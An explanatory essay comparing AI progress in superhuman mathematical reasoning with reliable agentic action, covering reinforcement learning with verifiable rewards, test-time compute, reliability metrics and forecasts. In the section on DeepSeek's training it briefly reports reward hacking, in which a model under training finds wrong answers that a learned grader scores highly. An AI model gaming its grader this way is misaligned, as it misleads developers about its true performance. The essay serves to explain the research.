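# Will AI reach superhuman reasoning before it can act reliably in the world?

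## What is being compared, and what would count as arriving first?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first pre-train it on an enormous collection of writing and computer code. The program repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions. The resulting model has a great deal of general knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers turn it into one with further training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

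Since late 2024, developers have applied reinforcement learning on a growing scale to problems whose answers a program can check. The resulting reasoning models write a long chain of working before they answer, often with false starts and corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by a large group of experts, describes them as mainstream and substantially better than earlier systems at hard mathematics, coding and science. Even after training, a model can do better when its user pays for more computation per answer.

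An agent is a language model with tools. Software around the model lets it open web pages, run code or change a database, and returns the results so the model can choose its next step. Most leading models now serve as both reasoning models and agents.

Reasoning models do well on problems like this one from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a three-hour contest for strong school students: find the sum of all number bases b, larger than 9, in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. In base b, these numerals equal b + 7 and 9b + 7. Because 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56, which leaves b = 21 and b = 49, with a sum of 70. The question contains all the information a solver needs, and a program with the answer key can mark it instantly. In an essay on reasoning models, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, calls such problems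 pure reasoning tasks, meaning abstract tasks whose solutions are easy to verify and for which the pre-training text already contains the relevant knowledge.

Office work is different. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on airline customer service, using a simulation called τ-bench. When a traveller writes in to change a flight, the agent must confirm who the traveller is, find the booking, work out whether the airline's rules permit the change, charge the right amount and change nothing else, while the traveller supplies the facts in any order. Each step would be easy for a new employee. In live use, though, a mistake can cost the airline or the traveller money, and there is no answer key for a new conversation.

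The dispute is over whether AI will beat every human at contest-style problems years before it can be trusted to run an airline service desk unsupervised. Its reasoning has to exceed that of the best people alive, while its actions only have to match those of an ordinary competent employee. For a person, it would be very odd to meet the harder standard first, but machines have produced reversals of that kind before, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox.

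### Narrow and general ability

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a proposal from Google DeepMind, helps keep the terms apart by sorting AI systems on a grid. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks.) The rows measure performance. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th, and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms all humans. The percentiles include only adults who have the relevant skill, so a rating for English prose excludes people who cannot write English.

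The two columns measure breadth. Narrow systems do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while general systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess program Stockfish were already superhuman narrow systems in 2023, when the best chatbots were at the lowest level of the general column. A general rating depends on the minimum performance a system achieves over most tasks, so a model can be superhuman at one task and still have a low general rating.

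Narrow superhuman ability, then, is performance above the best humans in one kind of task, with no claim about any other. The word "narrow" is too coarse, because a model that outdid every mathematician and every programmer would cover a far wider range of tasks than Stockfish, and the grid might still put the two in the same column. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) criticizes this two-way split and proposes five levels of generality instead. A later survey, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), repeats the criticism. The split does little harm to a comparison of which ability arrives first, provided that each claim names its task.

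*Levels of AGI* allows for AI to become superhuman at some tasks before it is generally competent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) goes further and expects the first system with median human ability across most cognitive tasks to be superhuman already at many of them. If that is right, some superhuman skill will precede general competence almost automatically. It is still unclear whether high-level reasoning will be among those early skills, and whether the gap will last months or years.

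### Which humans?

"Human-level" has no fixed meaning. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that the phrase doesn't specify which people, which tasks, or how much time and equipment the people get. People use it for three different standards, and easily switch between them when making claims about AI.

The lowest is the average expert. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, work through an example with the AIME. Human contestants averaged 6.24 points out of 15, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 13.2, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the average and, if human scores follow a bell curve, somewhere in the top 3%. On a set of visual puzzles the same model scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, about one standard deviation below. (Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, reached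 75% on the puzzles, so that particular hole closed within one generation.)

The model's mathematics score is far above the average contestant's, but no model could outscore the best contestants, because some students get perfect scores. A perfect score is only 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Results on this contest therefore cannot show that a model is better than every human, even when they are quoted that way.

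Percentile claims can also mislead because consistent results and a few very strong ones can produce the same overall rating. *ALE-Bench* (2025) tested models on programming contests in which entrants search for good solutions to optimisation problems. OpenAI's o4-mini-high earned a rating that would place it in the top 11.8% of human entrants, but it performed at a level of 1600 or better on only 32.5% of the problems, compared with 56.2% for humans in the same rating band.

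The next bar up is the best human, which is what "superhuman" ought to mean. This is easy to test in chess, because the champion can play the AI. In other fields, someone has to identify the best human first. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing AI with a large representative sample of educated adults. It treats the 99th percentile as a usable mark but the sample maximum with caution, because the uncertainty in a maximum is hard to estimate. The top scorer in a sample may also be far below the top of the profession.

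The last comparison is with the best human given the same time and tools, and it can completely change the verdict. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report results from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours the humans scored twice as high as the agents. They also describe a study in which an AI system diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult published medical cases, against an average of 20% for 21 physicians. The physicians were generalists who were not allowed to use search engines or consult colleagues, so the study was a fair test of their unaided knowledge but doesn't show how well doctors can diagnose with their usual resources.

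Some recent evaluations compare people and machines more carefully. *TasteVal* (2026), which covers the design of AI experiments, gives at least two specialists per task the same computing budget, hours and AI coding assistant as the machine, and uses the best human attempt as the standard. It also paid each specialist for 4 to 16 hours of preparatory reading. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), two people attempted every task, which was to build a working AI agent for a simulated business client, with an AI assistant of their own and a soft limit of four hours. Neither side was consistently ahead, but the machine trailed the stronger of the two people on most tasks, so the result is a draw or a human win depending on the standard used. Comparing the machine with the stronger person is still imperfect. It favours the humans because it sets the average of three machine attempts against the better of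 two human ones, but it also favours the machine, since the better of two volunteers is unlikely to be the best in the world.

Epoch AI gives the most exact standard for superhuman reasoning in mathematics. The system has 30 days to find a correct proof or disproof of an arbitrary mathematical statement, and over many statements it must succeed more often than any individual mathematician could in the same time. One spectacular proof would therefore fall far short. The standard sets a time limit but does not specify tools or cost.

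### What a system can do and what it will do

Measuring competent action requires measuring both peak capability, which is what a system can do at its best, and reliability, which is what it does nearly every time. Researchers often express the difference using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k equals p^k.

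Two imaginary agents attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A has a 60% chance of success on every attempt at each task. Agent B always succeeds on six of the tasks and never on the other four.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in five attempts (pass@5) | 99% | 60% |
| Five successes in five attempts (pass^5) | 8% | 60% |

Agents A and B would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark, which reports the average of single attempts. Agent A has much higher peak capability and would be more useful to a mathematician with a proof checker, because the checker filters out the failures. An airline would prefer Agent B, because it could use B for the six kinds of request B can handle and send the rest to a person.

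Consistency across repeated runs is only part of reliability. Drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering, Rabanser and colleagues also measure robustness (whether an agent treats "end my plan" the same as "cancel my subscription"), predictability (whether its stated confidence goes down when it is about to fail) and the severity of the harm when it fails. Their measure of consistency deliberately ignores skill, so an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. Reliable agency in the sense that matters for jobs therefore requires both skill and consistency. The agent must finish varied, loosely specified tasks to a professional standard nearly every time (professionals make mistakes too), without rescue by a person.

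The study ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task. Over those two years, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on airline service tasks and hardly at all on a more open-ended set of research tasks. Oddly, the agents handled broken tools better than reworded instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The evidence is thin in places because it comes from two benchmarks, one of which had only 26 tasks left after faulty ones were removed, and better software around the models might have changed the results. It is still the most direct side-by-side measurement of accuracy and reliability.

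*Levels of AGI* grades AI systems almost entirely on capability. Morris and colleagues hold that a system should qualify for a level once it demonstrates the required performance, whether or not it is deployed, although they concede that it may perform worse in use than in tests. That rule is sensible for classifying technology, but it would be a bad one for deciding whether to leave a system unsupervised.

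### Three possible answers

The first possibility is that superhuman reasoning arrives years before reliable action. According to Epoch AI, AI could surpass the brightest humans at structured argument while still struggling to operate ordinary business software through the screen. Evidence for this would be AI beating the best mathematicians on fresh problems, under something like the 30-day rule, while agents still failed routine computer work even with several attempts allowed. If agents caught up within a year or so, it would be fairer to say that the two arrived together.

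The second candidate is that both abilities arrive together. The same generations of models would meet both standards, and gains in mathematics would bring gains in pass^k on office tasks that nobody had specifically trained the models to do. The lack of specific training matters because companies train models for contests and office work at the same time, so both scores can rise without either ability helping the other. If this happened, employers would likely stop checking agents' output at about the time mathematicians could no longer outperform the models at mathematics.

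An intermediate answer is that agents become capable long before they become dependable. Ethan Mollick, a management professor quoted by Willison (2025), gave an early version of it in April 2025, when he called the newest models "Jagged AGI". He meant that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough to need an expert on hand. High pass@k with low pass^k on the same tasks would support this answer, as would agents that complete a long project once and fail on the next run, or firms that use agents widely but keep a person to approve the results. Rabanser and colleagues' findings fit this pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does too, noting that reliability is still a bottleneck while the complexity of automatable tasks is rising quickly. Agents that remained incapable even on their best runs would count against this answer.

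It is also easier to date the arrival of superhuman reasoning than that of reliable action. A correct proof of an open problem makes news the day someone checks it. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time takes about 300 consecutive successes on a fair sample of tasks, and most agent benchmarks run each task only a handful of times. Even if both abilities arrived in the same month, public evidence of the reasoning would probably appear first.

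## How does thinking longer make a model better at mathematics and programming?

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each fragment of text it produces, so if it has to answer a hard question at once, it can spend very little on it. Writing out the working first gives it more. The model also continues from its own text, which lets it build on results it has already written down. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) has an example from questions about probability and causation. A 32-billion-parameter model that researchers simply prompted to reason did better than one of the same size that they had trained to give the answer directly. (Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.)

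According to Epoch AI, models such as the original GPT-4 made poor use of longer reasoning, and improving their prompts soon brought sharply diminishing returns. Reasoning models do better because developers train them to use the extra length.

### Training on answers that a program can check

The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes it in detail. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, and trained it to reason without first showing it worked solutions to imitate. The result was R1-Zero, the predecessor of R1.

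At each training step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A program marked every attempt, by comparing the final answer with an answer key or by running the submitted code on a set of tests. In the simplest version of the scheme, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. (DeepSeek added a second reward for correct layout, which makes no difference to the logic.)

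The procedure then compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If a group has G attempts and attempt i earns the reward r_i, its "advantage" is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

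Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. The update therefore pushes each right attempt up three times as hard as it pushes each wrong one down. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so rare successes count for more. If all eight had failed or all eight had succeeded, every reward would have equalled the mean, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

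The training procedure keeps updates small in two ways. It limits how much credit it gives for changing the probability of an attempt in a single update, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced this copy every 400 steps.

The reward depends only on the result, so an attempt that reaches the right answer through a lucky mistake gets the same reward as a sound one, and the model gets no reward for writing more. R1-Zero's answers still grew steadily longer during training, presumably because attempts that included checks and second approaches were right more often. DeepSeek also saw a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait" when it went back over its work.

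After 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the most common of 16 answers counted as its answer. The score and the length of the answers both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to about 65,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Newer models have long since passed these scores, but R1-Zero showed publicly how far the method could take a model that had seen no worked solutions at this stage of training. The reinforcement learning behind R1 cost about $1 million, according to an estimate cited by Epoch AI, while leading companies often spent tens of millions of dollars on pre-training a single model.

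R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. To produce R1, DeepSeek added several training stages, beginning with a few thousand readable examples. R1 wrote much better and followed instructions more closely, but the added stages improved its mathematics only slightly. The AIME score fell to 59.0% after the first stage, and R1 finished at 79.8%, hardly above R1-Zero. The gain in competitive programming was larger, from the 80th percentile of human entrants to the 96th.

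DeepSeek did not use a trained model to grade answers to the reasoning problems, because in large training runs the model being trained tends to find wrong answers that such a grader scores highly. Researchers call this reward hacking. This kind of training therefore needs a grader that is both reliable and fast. DeepSeek made little use of this training even in software engineering, because tests there take a long time to run.

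### Spending more computation on each answer

Once a model has this training, its user can get better answers by letting it use more computation. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the reasoning model o1, charts accuracy on the AIME against the computation used for reinforcement learning and, separately, against the computation used for answering. Accuracy rises smoothly in both charts, but the horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplies the computation. A few more points of accuracy can therefore take several times as much computation as the last few did.

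The simplest way to use more computation on a question is to let the model write a longer chain of reasoning. A reasoning model partly adjusts the length itself, writing less for easy questions and more for hard ones, although DeepSeek found that R1 still wrote too much for some simple questions.

The user can also ask for several separate attempts. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, known as pass@k. This chance is 94% for eight attempts when p = 0.3, and 92% for 256 attempts even when p is only 0.01.

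Researchers don't know p, so they usually collect n attempts, count the c successes and calculate the share of all sets of k attempts that contain at least one success. This share is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of eight attempts are right, 15 of the 70 sets of four contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@4 is 79%.

The 94% chance that at least one of the eight answers is right is only useful to someone who can tell which one it is. A user who picks an answer at random still has a 30% chance of being right, the same as with a single attempt. Methods that use several attempts differ mainly in how they choose among them.

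#### Voting

The simplest way to choose among many attempts is to take the most common final answer. This needs no judge, but it works only if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one. If the right answer appears in 30% of attempts and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, a large enough vote will almost always pick the right one. But if one tempting wrong answer appears in 40% of attempts, the vote will almost always pick that instead.

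In OpenAI's results for o1, voting over 64 attempts raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 74% to 83%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it raised the score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and the biology score fell slightly. GPQA questions are multiple-choice, so wrong answers are more likely to match one another.

#### Selection by a verifier

A verifier can find the right answer even when few of a model's attempts reach it. When OpenAI used a trained scoring model to choose among 1,000 attempts at each AIME problem, o1 scored 93%.

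The company's entry in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, is a better illustration because we can use its scores to separate finding solutions from choosing them. A version of o1 with further programming training wrote many candidate programs for each of the six problems and could submit 50 per problem. It earned 213 points with OpenAI's selection method, which used the public tests, tests written by the model and a trained scorer. Choosing randomly from the same candidates would have earned 156. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362 without any selection method, which was above the gold-medal threshold. The model was already writing programs good enough for a gold medal, but OpenAI's selection method could not find them within 50 submissions.

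A trained verifier also makes mistakes, and a thorough search will find them. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model to score each step of a solution to school competition mathematics problems. They used the scores either to choose among complete solutions written by a version of Google's PaLM 2 or to guide a beam search, which generates several versions of the next step, keeps the highest-scoring ones and continues from those. Beam search helped on moderately hard problems. On easy problems, more of it lowered accuracy because it found wrong solutions that scored well, including some padded with repetitive steps and some only a step or two long.

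#### Proposing, criticising and revising

In the last method, one model proposes a solution, another criticises it and a third revises it. The criticism and revision repeat until the critic has no more objections or the budget runs out. A single model can also do all three jobs, with different instructions for each. In principle, revising is more efficient than starting over each time, because a nearly correct proof may need only one repair.

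Having a model criticize and revise its own answers helps only if the criticism is good. Snell and colleagues found that existing models were so poor at correcting themselves on request that the researchers had to train one specially to revise its answers. Even then, the model turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so they had to keep every version and choose among them by vote or with a verifier. With this selection, a chain of revisions did slightly better than the same number of independent attempts.

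Reasoning models have improved a great deal since then, but they are still weak at criticising solutions. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, gave nine of them school-level mathematics problems with solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, such as a missing step or a circular argument. Every model could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, but GPT-5 marked down only 51.6% of the flawed solutions, and the best of the nine, Claude Fable 5, marked down 83.4%. Many of the models solved the problem themselves, found that the answer matched, and then overlooked the flaw or justified it. A group of 195 people did almost as well at grading as at solving (75% against 81%), although on an easier selection of problems.

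The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because whether a missing step makes a short solution "flawed" depends partly on how strict the grader is, and the human graders were close to chance on those cases too. But the result fits the training method, which rewards right answers regardless of the steps. It also suggests that a loop of models will do better on problems with a checkable final answer than on proofs, where the argument is the answer. A formal proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step, removes that difficulty for any proof that someone can write in its language.

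#### How much the extra computation buys

Snell and colleagues found that revisions alone worked best on easy problems, while harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the method to suit the difficulty matched or beat ordinary best-of-many selection with about a quarter of the computation. On problems that a small model could already sometimes solve, extra computation at answering time could make it outperform a model about 14 times larger with the same total computation. On the hardest fifth of problems, extra attempts and search made almost no difference, and computation was better used to pre-train a larger model.

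The saving is somewhat overstated, because the researchers judged each problem's difficulty from 2,048 trial answers and did not count the computation needed to generate them. They acknowledged this and described the work as a first look at what good allocation could achieve. *SETS* (2025), which proposes a method for models to verify and correct their own answers, has a related weakness in its scaling curves. Each point on a curve shows the best result among all the settings tried at that level of computation, but a user facing a new problem would have to guess the best setting.

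Later experiments broadly support the view that allocating computation well improves results, and that no single rule for doing so covers every case. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, given enough well-directed attempts, outscored one with 405 billion on a set of 500 competition problems. A model with 7 billion beat o1 and R1 on the same set and on the 2024 AIME. The best method varied with the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) made a larger comparison, using eight open models, four sets of reasoning problems and more than 30 billion tokens of output. No method was best in every case, but for each type of model, the best available method kept improving as computation increased.

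These results come from problems with short, checkable answers, and the small models already had most of the knowledge needed to solve them. Making more attempts raises a model's chance of solving a problem, unless its chance on each attempt is effectively zero.

### Does the training add ability or draw it out?

RLVR has a similar limitation, because it can only reinforce right answers that the model has already produced. Some researchers therefore argue that it teaches a model nothing new and only makes it quicker to find solutions that were within its reach after pre-training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the question as fundamental and unresolved. If the sceptics are right, the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) sets a ceiling that did not exist for programs that learned the board game Go by reinforcement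 learning. Training could then produce a better mathematician than any human only if superhuman proofs were already among the base model's possible outputs.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities by allowing base models and their trained versions up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. A trained model with new abilities should solve problems that the base model cannot solve however often it tries. The trained models were far better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with diagrams.

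In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems and tested it at intervals. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Unseen problems, 1 attempt | Unseen problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
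| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After training, the model's first-attempt success on unseen problems nearly tripled, but the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell by five percentage points. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

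Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses, because it gets hundreds of attempts at each problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's working for the hardest AIME problems it had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one attempt used sound reasoning. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since it is almost impossible to pass a full set of tests by chance.

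The base model also already rated the trained model's solutions as likely, although this was checked on only two problems. When developers trained a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, a process called distillation, its results improved however many attempts it was allowed, so the test can detect new ability when it exists.

DeepSeek gives a similar explanation for R1. The pre-training text for DeepSeek-V3-Base contained a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek suggests that training on this text lets the model generate plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning can then pick out and strengthen the good ones.

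#### Objections to the ceiling

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the decline at 256 attempts to training for too long on problems the model can already solve, which makes its answers less varied. The decline can therefore hide gains elsewhere. The table above supports this explanation. Between steps 150 and 450, first-attempt success rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on unseen ones, and most of the decline at 256 attempts came in that period.

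The same paper tracks a set of problems that the base model could not solve and finds that a fair number became solvable during ordinary training. Some of this is expected by chance, and the paper includes an analysis of this noise. For example, a model with a one-in-a-thousand success rate on a problem will usually fail to solve it in 256 attempts, but will solve it in a second round of 256 about a quarter of the time. The result of a second experiment is harder to attribute to chance. Training only on the hardest problems, those with no successes in eight tries, raised the success rate at 256 attempts above that of the base model.

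A model can learn from problems it rarely solves, although a group of attempts that all fail teaches it nothing. A problem with a 1% success rate produces at least one success in about 8% of groups of eight, and that success has a large advantage. Very hard problems therefore give a weak signal, which is useful only in a training run that is long or concentrates on them.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to strengthen the signal. They used 256 attempts per problem to find the edge of a model's ability, gave it a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 problems near that edge, and then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three rounds of this raised the average success rate at 256 attempts by 9.8 points, while ordinary training lowered it by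 0.5 points. The improvement is large for so few examples, but the new ideas came from the stronger model. Yue and colleagues had already agreed that such a teacher can expand a model's abilities, so this is weak evidence about what a model can learn by itself.

Longer training is another possibility. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA report, describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised AI chip) on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. In long runs, a model's answers usually become too uniform, which leaves nothing new to reinforce. The researchers countered this by encouraging unlikely word choices, dropping questions on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and periodically replacing the reference copy that limits how far the model can change. First-attempt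 scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The results show that training can keep producing gains for much longer than most experiments last. But first-attempt scores would rise under either theory, so these figures don't favour one over the other.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined a model's internal activity at 13 points during training. They used probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from that activity, and found that the model's representation of reasoning mistakes did not become clearer. They conclude that training only brings out existing knowledge. Their other results fit that conclusion less well. First-attempt success rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Success in 256 attempts also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, although Yue and colleagues' experiments would lead us to expect a fall. The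 training also had such a small effect that there may have been little change for a probe to find.

#### When better steps amount to a new ability

Much of the disagreement may be about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the fact that a long solution is correct only if every step is, so the chance of success shrinks exponentially with length. For example, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a 50-step proof about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed about once in 13 attempts. The model can then prove a theorem that was out of reach in practice, without having learned any new kind of step.

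Yue and colleagues' result seems solid for ordinary, fairly short training on small models, but it doesn't seem to establish a ceiling for the method. They explicitly left open whether a model trained at larger scale would overtake the base model. Their 450-step run used fewer than half a million attempts, while R1-Zero's training used more than five million on a model nearly a hundred times larger.

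RLVR still needs a good base model. In the experiments on probability and causation, models with 3 billion parameters could not reason through the questions before or after RLVR, while larger models improved. Progress from RLVR therefore depends on better pre-training or another source of new ideas, such as a stronger teacher.

Even if training only draws out ability that a model already has, much of that ability is still untapped. Yue and colleagues compared six versions of the training algorithm. The best solved about 28% of unseen problems on the first attempt, while the base model, without this training, could solve 69% given 256 attempts.

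## Why expect superhuman reasoning to come before reliable action?

The clearest case for this order is Matthew Barnett's *The promise of reasoning models* (2025), an essay that Epoch AI published on February 28, 2025. Its argument starts from the cost of checking answers and has five premises:

1. Reinforcement learning works well only where developers can check many attempts quickly and cheaply.
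2. It also works best where the pre-training text already contains most of the knowledge the task requires.
3. Mathematics and contest programming meet both conditions.
4. Most economically valuable work meets neither.
5. Skill that a model gains on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to other work well enough to make up for the missing practice.

If all five hold, models will overtake the best mathematicians and programmers while they are still unreliable at ordinary jobs. Barnett argues for the first four and leaves the fifth unstated, but the conclusion depends on it. A model that learned from mathematics to plan and to notice its own errors, and then did the same at an airline service desk, would not need airline work to be easy to check. Four months later, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) supplied the fifth in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. They argue, without offering measurements,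 that abilities gained through reinforcement learning generalise poorly and that performance drops quickly outside the situations a model met in training.

The first premise follows from how reinforcement learning works, since a model learns only from graded attempts. Barnett compares a robot arm learning to load a dishwasher, where each attempt can take several minutes, with a model writing formal proofs, where a proof checker can grade many attempts in parallel. He expects this kind of training to take models past human level because, unlike pre-training, it doesn't depend on human examples. His precedent is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after DeepMind rapidly increased the computation used for its Go programs. In early 2025 companies had spent little on reinforcement learning for reasoning, so he thought a similar jump was still to come.

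Go is an imperfect precedent for formal proof. A Go program can play against itself, and every game produces new positions and a definite result. A formal proof can also be checked with certainty, but somebody has to supply statements that are worth proving and of the right difficulty.

Barnett's example of work that fails both conditions is video editing. The web is full of instructions for editing software, so a model can learn from text how to trim a clip. Good editors can tell whether a particular cut looks right, but hardly any of that knowledge is written down, so pre-training can't supply it. Reinforcement learning can't easily supply it either, because a person would have to watch the result and judge individual decisions. R1-Zero's training used more than five million attempts. Grading that many at five minutes each would take about 200 working years.

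Many office tasks are easier to grade than a video. For example, after an agent changes a booking, a program can check the database against the expected result. Barnett's definition of pure reasoning is also loose. He counts a task as pure reasoning if another language model can reliably judge the answers, and he thinks this could include legal writing, financial modelling and even analytic philosophy, where readers can recognise a strong argument without being able to prove it correct. His example is a 1975 paper by Paul Grice. If models became better judges, more jobs would therefore count as pure reasoning, possibly including video editing.

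### The forecast

In Epoch AI's essay, Barnett gives a roughly 3 in 5 chance that an AI will meet the 30-day standard for superhuman mathematics by the end of 2027. To meet it, an AI must autonomously prove or disprove arbitrary statements with a higher average accuracy than any individual mathematician could achieve in the same time.

Barnett expects reliable computer-control agents to arrive "significantly later" than high-quality reasoning models, but he doesn't give a date, a probability or a test of reliability. This makes his prediction about the order much harder to score than the one about mathematics. He adds that AI will need further breakthroughs in autonomy, long-term memory, robotics, and image and sound processing before it can do all valuable work.

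Some mathematicians have moved towards Barnett's view of their own field. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, of the University of Toronto, bet Tamay Besiroglu at three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not autonomously produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him as now expecting to lose. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and was about to join OpenAI's safety team, goes further and is confident that AI will "very shortly" be robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians do.

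### How much work can developers make checkable?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei turns the first premise into a general law. He argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Wei lists five properties that make this training easier: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the quality of the answer, and a grader can rank answers from better to worse. Finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of a given size has all five. A new diet has almost none. Anyone can propose one in a sentence, but finding out whether it makes people healthier takes years.

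Wei's evidence is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. But he notes that a benchmark without a quick, objective check would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks and can't show that they are harder for AI. The law is also difficult to refute, because if AI fails to solve an easily checked problem, a defender can always say that the problem wasn't solvable. It is still a good rule of thumb, because a system that learns from grades will learn faster when they are quick and accurate.

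Wei also observes that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. Once someone has written an answer key or a thorough set of tests, a program can grade any number of attempts. Barnett's claim that most jobs lack an easy way to check the work therefore depends partly on the tools of early 2025, which have since improved.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is hard to tell whether a computer-use agent succeeded. The agent may take hundreds of steps, and the crucial mistake may be visible in only one screenshot. It may book the right table through a different website from the one the user named, which most users would forgive, or buy the right product but add an unwanted warranty, which they would not. Two earlier automatic checkers often missed such failures. WebJudge accepted at least 22%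 of failed attempts, and WebVoyager accepted at least 45%.

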